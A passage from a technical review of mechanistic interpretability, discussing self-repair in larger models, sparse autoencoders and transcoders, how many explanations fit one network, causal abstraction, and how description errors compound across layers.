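The studies also measure different things. Gong and colleagues score changes across the whole vocabulary. By their squared measure, less than 1% of each documented backup head's effect lies along the difference between the two names, so a head can score highly while contributing little to the right answer.

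Whether "backup" or "counterweight" is the better word depends on the head. L10H7 is clearly a counterweight, since it pushes against the right answer in the intact model and does so less after the damage. L10H2 pushes slightly toward the right answer overall in the intact model, and more strongly after the damage. It still counts as a counterweight because the definition requires only a negative slope, so for heads like this one, both words describe the same measurements.

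### How repair changes with model size

Most of this evidence comes from a model with 124 million parameters. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked what happens in larger ones. They studied the indirect object task in six Pythia models, which have between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and had the same training data in the same order. In each, they removed the heads that copy the right name to the output, and split the consequences into

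$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the deficit, the direct contribution that the removed heads no longer make, and $H$ is the harm, the actual fall in the logit difference. The other terms measure repair. $R$ comes from weaker suppression by heads such as L10H7, $B$ from all the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ from the final normalisation.

Removing the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same deficit of 0.5 logits. The smallest model recovered the full deficit and ended up about 0.05 logits above where it started. The largest recovered about a quarter, leaving a deficit of 0.38 logits. One reason is that the smallest model suppresses the right answer more to begin with, by 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest, so it has more suppression to release.

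In a second experiment on 2,000 new prompts, with deficits of about 0.8, repair seemed to drop abruptly with model size rather than gradually. Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters repaired the whole deficit, the 2.8-billion model repaired a little under half, and the two largest repaired about a third. The mechanism also varied between models. At 410 million parameters, most of the repair came from released suppression, while at 1 billion that contributed nothing and nearly all of the positive response came from a single backup head. The comparison includes only one training run of each size, so some of these differences may be accidents of training. However, larger models also repaired less in another family, OPT. When Gupta and colleagues damaged the copying heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest OPT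 model to 98% in the largest, and from 55% to 91% in Pythia.

Backups can remain active even when net repair is smaller. When Gupta and colleagues also held the responding heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not adjust to the damage, the harm increased at every model size. In the largest model it rose by 0.30, although the total response of the surviving heads, excluding suppressors, was only 0.07. Other heads that move in the opposite direction may undo some of what that model's 34 responding heads restore, but nobody has tested this.

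Another of their experiments is relevant to the dispute about counterweights. They blocked the copying heads' output from reaching selected later heads, but not the rest of the network, instead of deleting the copying heads entirely. The suppressing heads then suppressed less, as they would if they respond directly to that output. The backup heads did not contribute more, although they had after a full deletion, so they seem to react to wider changes in the network. A fixed coupling between two components describes the suppressing heads well, but for the backup heads it leaves out whatever lies between the two.

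Weaker repair in larger models partly helps researchers who explain a network by removing its parts one at a time, because the loss of a part is then more likely to show in the output. But repair is only one source of interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two ways of scoring heads disagreed more in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 small. Chains of heads that depend on one another also cause this kind of disagreement, and Gupta and colleagues did not measure whether those chains weaken with size.

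## The difficulty of choosing the right parts

So far the parts have mostly been attention heads, MLPs and neurons. Measuring how heads interact assumes that heads are worth describing one at a time, which may be false. Someone who divides a network in the wrong places can describe every part correctly and still not understand how the whole network works.

### Nefdt's puzzle

In *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines* (2020), the philosopher Ryan Nefdt considers the sentence "A man walked into the room". It divides naturally into "a man", "walked" and "into the room". It could also be divided into "a", "man walked", "into the" and "room". Both divisions use every word exactly once, but pieces such as "into the" are little help in working out what the sentence means. Nefdt concludes that compositionality requires the whole to have meaningful parts, and that anyone deriving its meaning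 from those parts must be able to identify them.

Nefdt argues that we can't tell whether a deep network meets either demand. Engineers choose the architecture and know every function in it, but they don't know which aspects of the input the calculation depends on. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the uncertainty carries over from layer to layer.

Finding meaningful parts isn't enough either. Nefdt describes a child, Arthur, who knows when to say "Rain is falling" but learned the sentence as a single chunk, and so doesn't understand "This apple is falling". A linguist can split Arthur's sentence into meaningful words, although Arthur never used them to work out its meaning. Similarly, a researcher could divide a network's behaviour into sensible steps that the network does not carry out.

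Nefdt is pessimistic partly because training keeps changing the weights, so no part has a stable role. This problem goes away once training ends, but the question of which parts to look for remains.

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate a bad division with a toy network that names an animal and its colour. In the original diagram, the colour module receives a hidden representation from the animal pathway, so the two tasks look entangled. But replacing the colour module with one that reads only its own features leaves the outputs unchanged and reveals two separate mechanisms. Someone could describe each module in the original diagram accurately and still miss this separation.

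### Three features in two dimensions

In a trained network, the usual suspect is superposition. Suppose that a layer has two neurons but has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it concerns law and whether it concerns sport. The layer can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

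If the features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the layer's activation is $x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + x_3 d_3$. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The overlap (dot product) between any two directions is −½.

When the text is in French and has neither of the other features, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero. When the text is in French and concerns law, the activation is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU keeps the two correct features, but at half strength. When all three features are present, they cancel and the activation is $(0, 0)$, the same as when none are present.

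A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but this works well only if the features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) found that small networks learned to squeeze many features into few dimensions when each feature was rarely active. More dimensions help a great deal. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04, so the stream can hold far more than 768 features if few of them are active at once.

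We can describe the two neurons in the example exactly. The first computes $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 + x_3)$, and the second computes about $0.87\,(x_2 - x_3)$. Together, these formulas determine everything the layer passes on. But in words, the second neuron "goes up for law and down for sport", which sounds like a strange concept to expect in a network. The layer is simpler to describe using three directions, one for each feature, and neither neuron corresponds to law or sport by itself.

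### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions from the activations alone. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that the SAE uses few features for each input. The directions make up the SAE's dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

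An SAE on an MLP's output can reveal which features are present there, but not how the MLP computed them. A transcoder is meant to show how. It learns to predict the MLP's output from the same input, also through a wide layer in which few units are active, so it can stand in for the MLP. Each of its features reads one direction and writes another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses these directions to separate the part of a connection between features that depends on the input from the part fixed by the weights. If an earlier feature acts on a later one directly through the residual stream, its effect is roughly its current activation multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. The activation changes with the input, but the overlap depends only on the weights.

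Both methods find good parts only if their assumptions hold. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that anyone who uses an SAE is committed to the theory that features are directions and are rarely active. Some versions keep only the strongest activations on each input, which adds the assumption that a feature is seldom both weak and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard such commitments as a defect, since no method can separate features without assuming something about them. But an SAE will still return a list of features even if the network represents something in another way.

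### Parts that change with the dictionary

The features depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher has to choose. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same one-layer transformer. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, which responded mainly to letters in base64, to digits in base64, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

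The example with two neurons shows why the penalty on activity can produce new parts. An SAE with three directions describes a text on French law with two active features, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A larger dictionary can add a fourth direction, $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, and describe the same text with one active feature, at a penalty of $\lambda$. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly. If French law is common in the data, training therefore favours a separate "French law" feature whenever the dictionary has room for one, even though the network is the same in both cases.

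Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs of any size recover a unique and complete list of basic features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some served the same function as features the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained another SAE on the feature directions of a large one and found that many of these were combinations of other features. For instance, a feature for Einstein broke down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Because small dictionaries omit features and large ones contain combinations, Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

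When finer features are subdivisions of a coarser one, as the base64 features are, both levels can be right, like a city map and a road atlas. But often the finer features aren't subdivisions. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to respond to every word with a certain first letter but didn't respond to particular words. A feature for words starting with S might not respond to "short", because a separate feature for "short" already carried that information. The label "starts with S" then looks right on almost every example but has exceptions that nobody would guess from it. Bussmann and colleagues have since reduced the problem with "Matryoshka" SAEs, in which the general features have to reconstruct the activation without help from the specific ones.

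The features can also change when the size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. Nefdt proposed looking for structure shared by different networks trained on the same data, but here most of the features differ between two analyses of a single network. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the failure modes of SAEs, along with splitting, absorption and duplicate features. The unshared features may still be meaningful, since each run may find a different sample of a much larger set.

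### Many circuits for one small network

With an SAE, you can always suspect that a better method would give a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by choosing a network so small that they could try every candidate. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. You can compute XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, you can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or you can check whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true.

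Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are subnetworks that still give the right answers by themselves. They tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85. They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Several labels can fit the same neuron. For example, if a neuron's value is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are, then it is an OR gate if values of 1 and 2 count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. A labelling was valid only if the later neurons were consistent with it. Even so, there were 45,543 valid labellings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

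They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each placement by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

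These results assume that an explanation is a set of logic gates, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a harmless neuron or connection, so the total overstates the number of distinct explanations. But for the wider networks, Méloux and colleagues left out the larger circuits because there were too many to check, so those figures are lower bounds.

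The problem may also come from giving a network far more capacity than it needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though adding gates beyond the fourth did not reduce it significantly. A language model uses its weights for many tasks, so it may have fewer rival explanations for each. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has counted the alternatives in a language model, and the indirect object circuit could have many.

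### Mappings that do the work themselves

The placement test is an instance of causal abstraction. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. How informative this is depends on what counts as a matching part.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with four objects. The answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm records whether the first pair matches ($B_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), then checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. In a network that had learned this task, no group of neurons corresponded to these two variables. Researchers found both variables when they rotated the space of activations and used directions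 instead of neurons. The mapping from variables to parts of the network therefore needs some freedom, as one would expect if features are in superposition.

Allowing too much freedom in choosing the parts leads to odd results. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit, in which $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies $D_2$. Changing $D_1$ therefore has no effect on the output. But $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, so you can convert the variables of either circuit into those of the other without losing information. A sufficiently permissive definition then implies that this second circuit implements the obvious algorithm, even though you would have to rewrite how it computes $D_2$ to imitate a change to $B_1$.

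Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how bad this can get. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
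- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

Because the activations contain enough information to identify the input, an unrestricted mapping can determine which inputs are involved, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to supply activations that distinguish the inputs and produce the output.

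Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings on Pythia language models with the indirect object task. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. They measured how often the model's output after a swap agreed with the algorithm's. With a flexible enough mapping, agreement was perfect even for models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. With mappings limited to rotations, agreement in the 410-million-parameter model rose only as the model learned the task.

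One reply is that these mappings overfit. They worked on new sentences, but agreement was low when the sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Testing on unfamiliar inputs therefore catches at least some empty explanations that an ordinary held-out test would miss. Such a lookup may also be hard to learn. The theorem covers an algorithm that copies the first object in the matching task, but in practice even the flexible mappings stayed near 50% on it, perhaps because they were too small.

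Another reply is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known case of a pretrained language model storing a variable of this kind non-linearly, although there was one in small recurrent networks. The theorem doesn't apply under this restriction, but some false matches are still possible. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

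Let the neuron's value $g$ be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and let the number direction $n$ be −½ for singular and ½ for plural. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

$$u = \frac{g + n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{g - n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If we keep $w$ from a sentence about the man and copy $u$ from a sentence about the woman, converting back gives $n = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the model continues with "are" even though both subjects are singular. This happens because the rotation has combined a direction that carries information about gender with another that changes the output, although the model itself never connects them. An experimenter who saw only the swap and its result might wrongly conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

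Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found such parasite features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations. A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a feature is real. We would also want evidence that the two directions are connected when the model runs normally.

### When several explanations predict equally well

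If all the surviving explanations make the same predictions, it may not matter which one we use. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can write in a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian form. The two forms use different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could take the same attitude, as defenders of methods that search for linear mappings have done.

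This argument is convincing when the alternatives make the same predictions for every input and every intervention and differ only in notation, as with two networks whose neurons are rescaled versions of each other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction of a model carries over to a version with reversibly recoded variables, so either version can be used without loss. But "predicts equally well" usually means equally well on the tests that someone ran. For example, the mappings that failed on new names had predicted perfectly on earlier tests.

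Composition raises a further problem, even if every candidate is exactly right. Suppose two people each explain one stage of a network that does the four-object task. One describes the first stage with $D_1$ and $D_2$, while the other describes the second stage as checking whether the two variables it receives are equal. Each description belongs to a different correct account of the whole. The combined explanation checks whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$, which only determines whether the second pair matches. If neither pair matches, the right answer is "yes", but the combined explanation gives "no". People who explain different parts of a network therefore need to agree on one division, even if many would work.

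Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network's behaviour has a single underlying explanation, the "ur-explanation", which is an idealised account in terms of the structure the network has learned. They also think that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and purposes. These claims are compatible because people can simplify the same mechanism in different ways. But Méloux and colleagues found thousands of incompatible candidates that pass the usual tests, so passing them is not enough to identify the ur-explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, because simplicity did not single out one candidate in their experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should make an account false.

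It may be possible to compare explanations without first choosing between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that neither circuits nor their alignments are unique. It compresses each circuit into a chain with one representation per layer, which makes circuits easier to compare.

### Five ways to divide a network

Gauderis and colleagues arrange interpretability methods in five levels by how closely the parts of the explanation must follow those of the original network.

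Post-hoc methods, such as saliency maps, don't construct parts. They give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function in different ways, so they can't detect the differences that Méloux and colleagues counted.

Architectural methods use the parts the network already has, such as the heads in the indirect object circuit. These parts are easy to locate and remove. But these methods can't isolate a mechanism that is spread over several heads, or one that shares a head or neuron with others, as "law" does in the two-neuron layer.

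Piecewise methods, including transcoders, replace one component at a time with something more readable and require each replacement to behave like the original. They can separate features that share an MLP, but they can't reveal a feature that exists only across several layers, because each layer's replacement has to match that layer. Any regrouping that moved part of the computation from one layer to another would fail this requirement, even if the network as a whole computed the same thing.

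Global methods require only that the whole replacement behave like the whole network. Gauderis and colleagues classify attribution graphs, which trace how features across many layers contribute to an output, as global. These methods can find mechanisms that cross layers, but a part of the replacement need not correspond to any particular part of the original. Claiming that a step happens in a certain layer therefore requires a further argument, such as one based on the fact that layers add to the residual stream. The global requirement is also weaker, so more sets of parts can meet it. If the matches are exact, every set that passes the piecewise test also passes the global one, but some sets pass only the global test.

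Intrinsic methods build a network that is readable from the start, for example by training a transformer in which most weights are zero. This gives researchers the most freedom to obtain good parts, and they can study the network itself instead of a replacement. But the resulting explanation is about the new network, so a company that wants to explain its existing model's behavior would need separate evidence that the two work the same way.

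## How errors grow when part descriptions are chained

Even when researchers have divided a network into parts and described each one, the descriptions are rarely exact. A transcoder, a readable replacement for an MLP, only approximates the MLP's output, and a phrase such as "copies the name it attends to" leaves out far more. When the descriptions are chained, each one receives the errors of the one before it, so the combined description can be badly wrong about the whole network even if the description of each part is nearly right.

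### A bound on the total error

Let $f_l$ be the function that layer $l$ computes and $g_l$ the description of it. From the same input, $a_0 = b_0$, the network produces the activations $a_l = f_l(a_{l-1})$, and the chained descriptions produce $b_l = g_l(b_{l-1})$. Assume that each description is within $e$ of its layer, and that no layer moves two inputs more than $K$ times as far apart as they were. Then

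$$\|a_l - b_l\| \;\le\; \|f_l(a_{l-1}) - f_l(b_{l-1})\| + \|f_l(b_{l-1}) - g_l(b_{l-1})\| \;\le\; K\,\|a_{l-1} - b_{l-1}\| + e.$$

Each layer stretches the error it inherits by up to $K$ and adds up to $e$ of its own. After $L$ layers, the total is at most

$$e\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{L-1}).$$

With $e = 0.01$ and twelve layers, this is 0.12 if $K = 1$, 0.21 if $K = 1.1$ and about 41 if $K = 2$. If $K = 0.5$, it stays below 0.02 for any number of layers. But $K$ is at least 1 for any transformer layer that ignores some direction of the residual stream, because an error in that direction passes through unchanged.

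This bound is the best possible given only $e$ and $K$, because some networks reach it. For example, if every layer doubles its input, and every description doubles its input and adds 0.01, the error after twelve layers is exactly 40.95.

The second term in the derivation compares the layer with its description at $b_{l-1}$, the slightly wrong input that the earlier descriptions produced. Researchers usually measure a transcoder's accuracy on the network's real activations, which correspond to $a_{l-1}$. One can rearrange the derivation to use that measurement, but $K$ must then limit how much the description, rather than the layer, stretches differences between inputs. Both versions require knowing how the description behaves on inputs that the network itself never produces.

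### Why worst-case bounds can be far too high

The bound assumes that every error points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, a layer that doubles one direction of a 768-dimensional stream and leaves the others unchanged has $K = 2$, but a small error in a random direction typically grows by only about 0.2%.

Bounds also become loose when they don't include how quantities are related. The earlier network that copies a number and subtracts one copy from the other always outputs zero. If the number lies between 0 and 1, so does each copy, but from these ranges alone we can conclude only that the output lies between −1 and 1.

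*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a partial remedy for this. Suppose one quantity is roughly $y$ and another is roughly $-y$, where $y$ ranges from 0 to 10, and both also vary slightly with other things. Their sum is always close to zero. But minimising each separately gives about 0 for the first (at $y = 0$) and about −10 for the second (at $y = 10$), so the lower bound on the sum is about −10, even though $y$ can't be both 0 and 10. The remedy is to average the first quantity at each value of $y$, then move that average from the first quantity to the second before minimising. The large terms then cancel, and only the small variations have to be bounded separately.

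### Proofs about a model that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues developed this trick while trying to turn explanations of a model into short proofs that the model performs well. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, on a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiments, the model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. They all work in much the same way. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

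A compact proof combines a general argument with a calculation on one model's weights to establish a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The proof must assume that anything the explanation of the model does not cover takes its most harmful value. A good explanation should therefore allow a short proof with a tight bound, one close to the model's actual accuracy.

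The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, so it needs no explanation of how the model works. It takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy. A second proof separates what the head attends to, what it copies and what bypasses it, and then only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. This takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention rises with the size of the number. One of these takes about 2 million operations and guarantees at least 70.2%, or only 34.9% without the averaging trick.

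Gross and colleagues tried 102 such proof strategies. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, so a tighter guarantee is some evidence that the explanation is faithful.

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The main obstacle was what remained of each matrix after the researchers removed the patterns they understood, because these remainders look like noise. For one model, they calculated how much the product of the four remainders could change the difference between two scores. They did this with a series of methods, each keeping less information than the last about how the matrices fit together.

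| Method | Largest change in a score difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look at the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply these figures | 43 |
| Use a cheaper overestimate of each matrix's stretching, then multiply | 2,732 |

On the same scale, a number's score rises by about 7 for each step up in size, so the true error of 1.85 is too small to make the head score a smaller number above a larger one. But 2,732 is several times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63, so a proof that relies on it guarantees essentially nothing. The reasoning behind the powers of $K$ also applies to the last two rows, with four matrices in place of twelve layers. A more careful method reduced the figure to 5.67 without multiplying all four matrices together,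 but a version that needs little enough compute for much larger models gave 97.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise of this kind does not build up. If they are right, someone could understand every pattern in a network and still need a long calculation to show that the remaining noise is harmless. That calculation is easy in a one-layer model, but a network with many nonlinear layers has no single product to multiply out.

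### Later proofs and certificates

Yip and colleagues soon extended compact proofs to a model that does modular addition, and Wu and colleagues extended them to models that combine the elements of a mathematical group. In the second case, two earlier teams had published contradictory explanations of the same model, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations*. Wu and colleagues showed that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. Researchers can therefore choose between rival explanations without relying on which one sounds more plausible.

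In all of this work, people had to write the proof for each model and task by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE except that a single set of features reconstructs the activations of many layers. The proof uses the recursion above, with a separate $K$ for each layer, and splits each layer's own error into two parts. One part comes from interactions between features inside the layer, and the other from inaccuracies in the crosscoder's description of what single features do.

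For a language model with 33 million parameters, the resulting bound is useful within one MLP layer but rules nothing out for the whole model. The reconstructions also get worse with depth. They scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last, on a scale where 1 means the model performs as well as before and 0 means it does no better than with that layer's MLP removed. Training crosscoders whose features interact less is one way to tighten the bound. In a crosscoder trained with a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% in an ordinary crosscoder.

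In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use software that proves limits on what a neural network can output. For a given sentence, they replace some of the words with synonyms and build a region around the resulting activations. They prove an upper limit on the difference between a layer and its SAE or transcoder anywhere in that region, and search for inputs that show how large the difference actually gets. In GPT-2, both the proven limit and the largest difference found rise towards the later layers, so loose proofs alone don't explain the growth. Taking the proof into account when training an SAE cut the proven limit by about 90%.

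These certificates cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff found that carrying a region through the attention and MLP layers often makes it too large to be informative, which is the same problem of forgotten relations. They instead propose checking that every possible output of one block falls inside the region already verified for the next. So far, this check fails. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region is about five times too small. Even a complete chain of such checks would only compare each stand-in with its layer on the model's own activations. To guarantee how the stand-ins behave together, the regions would also have to include the errors that the stand-ins introduce.

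### Average-case estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest settling for the typical case instead of the worst case. They point to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu to treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and then revise the estimate.

If each of the twelve errors of 0.01 is equally likely to be positive or negative and $K = 1$, the typical total is about 0.035, compared with 0.12 in the worst case. But if every layer doubles the error it receives, the typical total is still about 24, compared with 41, because the earliest errors dominate and there are too few of them to cancel. An average-case estimate therefore needs to use the typical amount of stretching as well as random signs. In high dimensions, using typical stretching could lower the estimate more than using random signs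 does.

But such an estimate can be too low. If we assume that the two copies in the copy-and-subtract network are independent, we expect the output to vary when it is always zero, which at least errs on the side of caution. If the next layer adds the copies instead, the same assumption gives half the true variance. A worst-case bound is never too low, so someone who wants to rule out a rare but dangerous behaviour has reason to prefer it, although a vacuous bound can't rule out the behaviour either.

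### What happens when the replacements run together

One can also put the stand-ins into the network and measure how much worse it predicts text. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the network gives the actual next token a higher probability.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this with a four-layer language model of 67 million parameters, whose loss is 2.71. They trained a transcoder for each MLP separately. Inserting one transcoder at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, depending on the transcoders, and inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. If the low and high ends of the two ranges come from the same transcoders, the increase from all four is about 4.3 to 5.2 times the increase from one. If the error had doubled at every layer, the ratio would have been fifteen. The comparison is rough because loss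 doesn't measure the distance between activations, but errors in this model seem to do somewhat more than add up, and to grow much less than they would with a pessimistic $K$.

Even a rise of 0.13 is not negligible, because it returns the loss to 2.84, a level the model had already reached with about 27% of its training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features left the model performing as if it had received 10% of its training compute.

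They then trained the transcoders to preserve the model's final output with all four in place. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's activations, and in the other, it received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the loss rose when they tested each version with both kinds of input. The last row shows their own method, which splits the model's weights into parameter components instead of fitting new functions to its activations.

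| | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter components | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

The first row shows what happens when descriptions are accurate only on inputs from the real network. The second row is more worrying if the transcoders are meant as explanations. These transcoders do well together partly because each has learned to compensate for the mistakes of the ones before it. A description that is right only when its neighbours are wrong in a particular way doesn't really describe its own layer, so good performance by a complete set of replacements is weak evidence that the individual replacements are correct. Parameter components are steadier, although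 the best transcoders beat them under the conditions those transcoders were trained for.

Replacing every MLP at once also greatly increases the loss in other kinds of model. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper on a 410-million-parameter model of cell biology, reports that replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing them entirely raised it to 12.67. By this measure, the transcoders recovered 79% of what the MLPs contribute, but the typical probability of the right token still fell by a factor of about 8.6, assuming the loss is in nats, as is usual.

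The position of the replaced layers matters too. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced only the last few MLPs, but got worse when they replaced all of them at every position in the image. This fits the bound, since an early error passes through more layers, though the early layers may also be harder to imitate. Image generators have an even longer chain, because they run the same network several times, feeding each result into the next run. *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaces all 32 MLPs of such a model, therefore tests the finished images as well as each transcoder's accuracy.

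Reducing the error in each layer doesn't always bring the whole model's predictions closer to the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, replaced the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B with versions that kept only the most active neurons and passed the result through a learned linear correction. These versions reproduced each MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, yet they kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original's. Further corrections improved the layer-by-layer accuracy without improving the predictions. Whether later layers respond to an error evidently matters more than its size, which is all that $e$ measures. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their corrections partly on the whole model's predictions, so some of the advantage may come from the kind of compensation that Bushnaq and colleagues found.

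### Error terms in attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. If its transcoders simply fed into one another, their errors could build up until the graph explained an output that the model never gave. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this by adding a correction at every layer. On the chosen prompt, they calculate

$$\varepsilon_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(x_l) - \mathrm{transcoder}_l(x_l)$$

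and add this error term to the transcoder's output. The next layer then receives exactly what it would have received in the original model, so no error carries over, and the final output matches exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values for that prompt.

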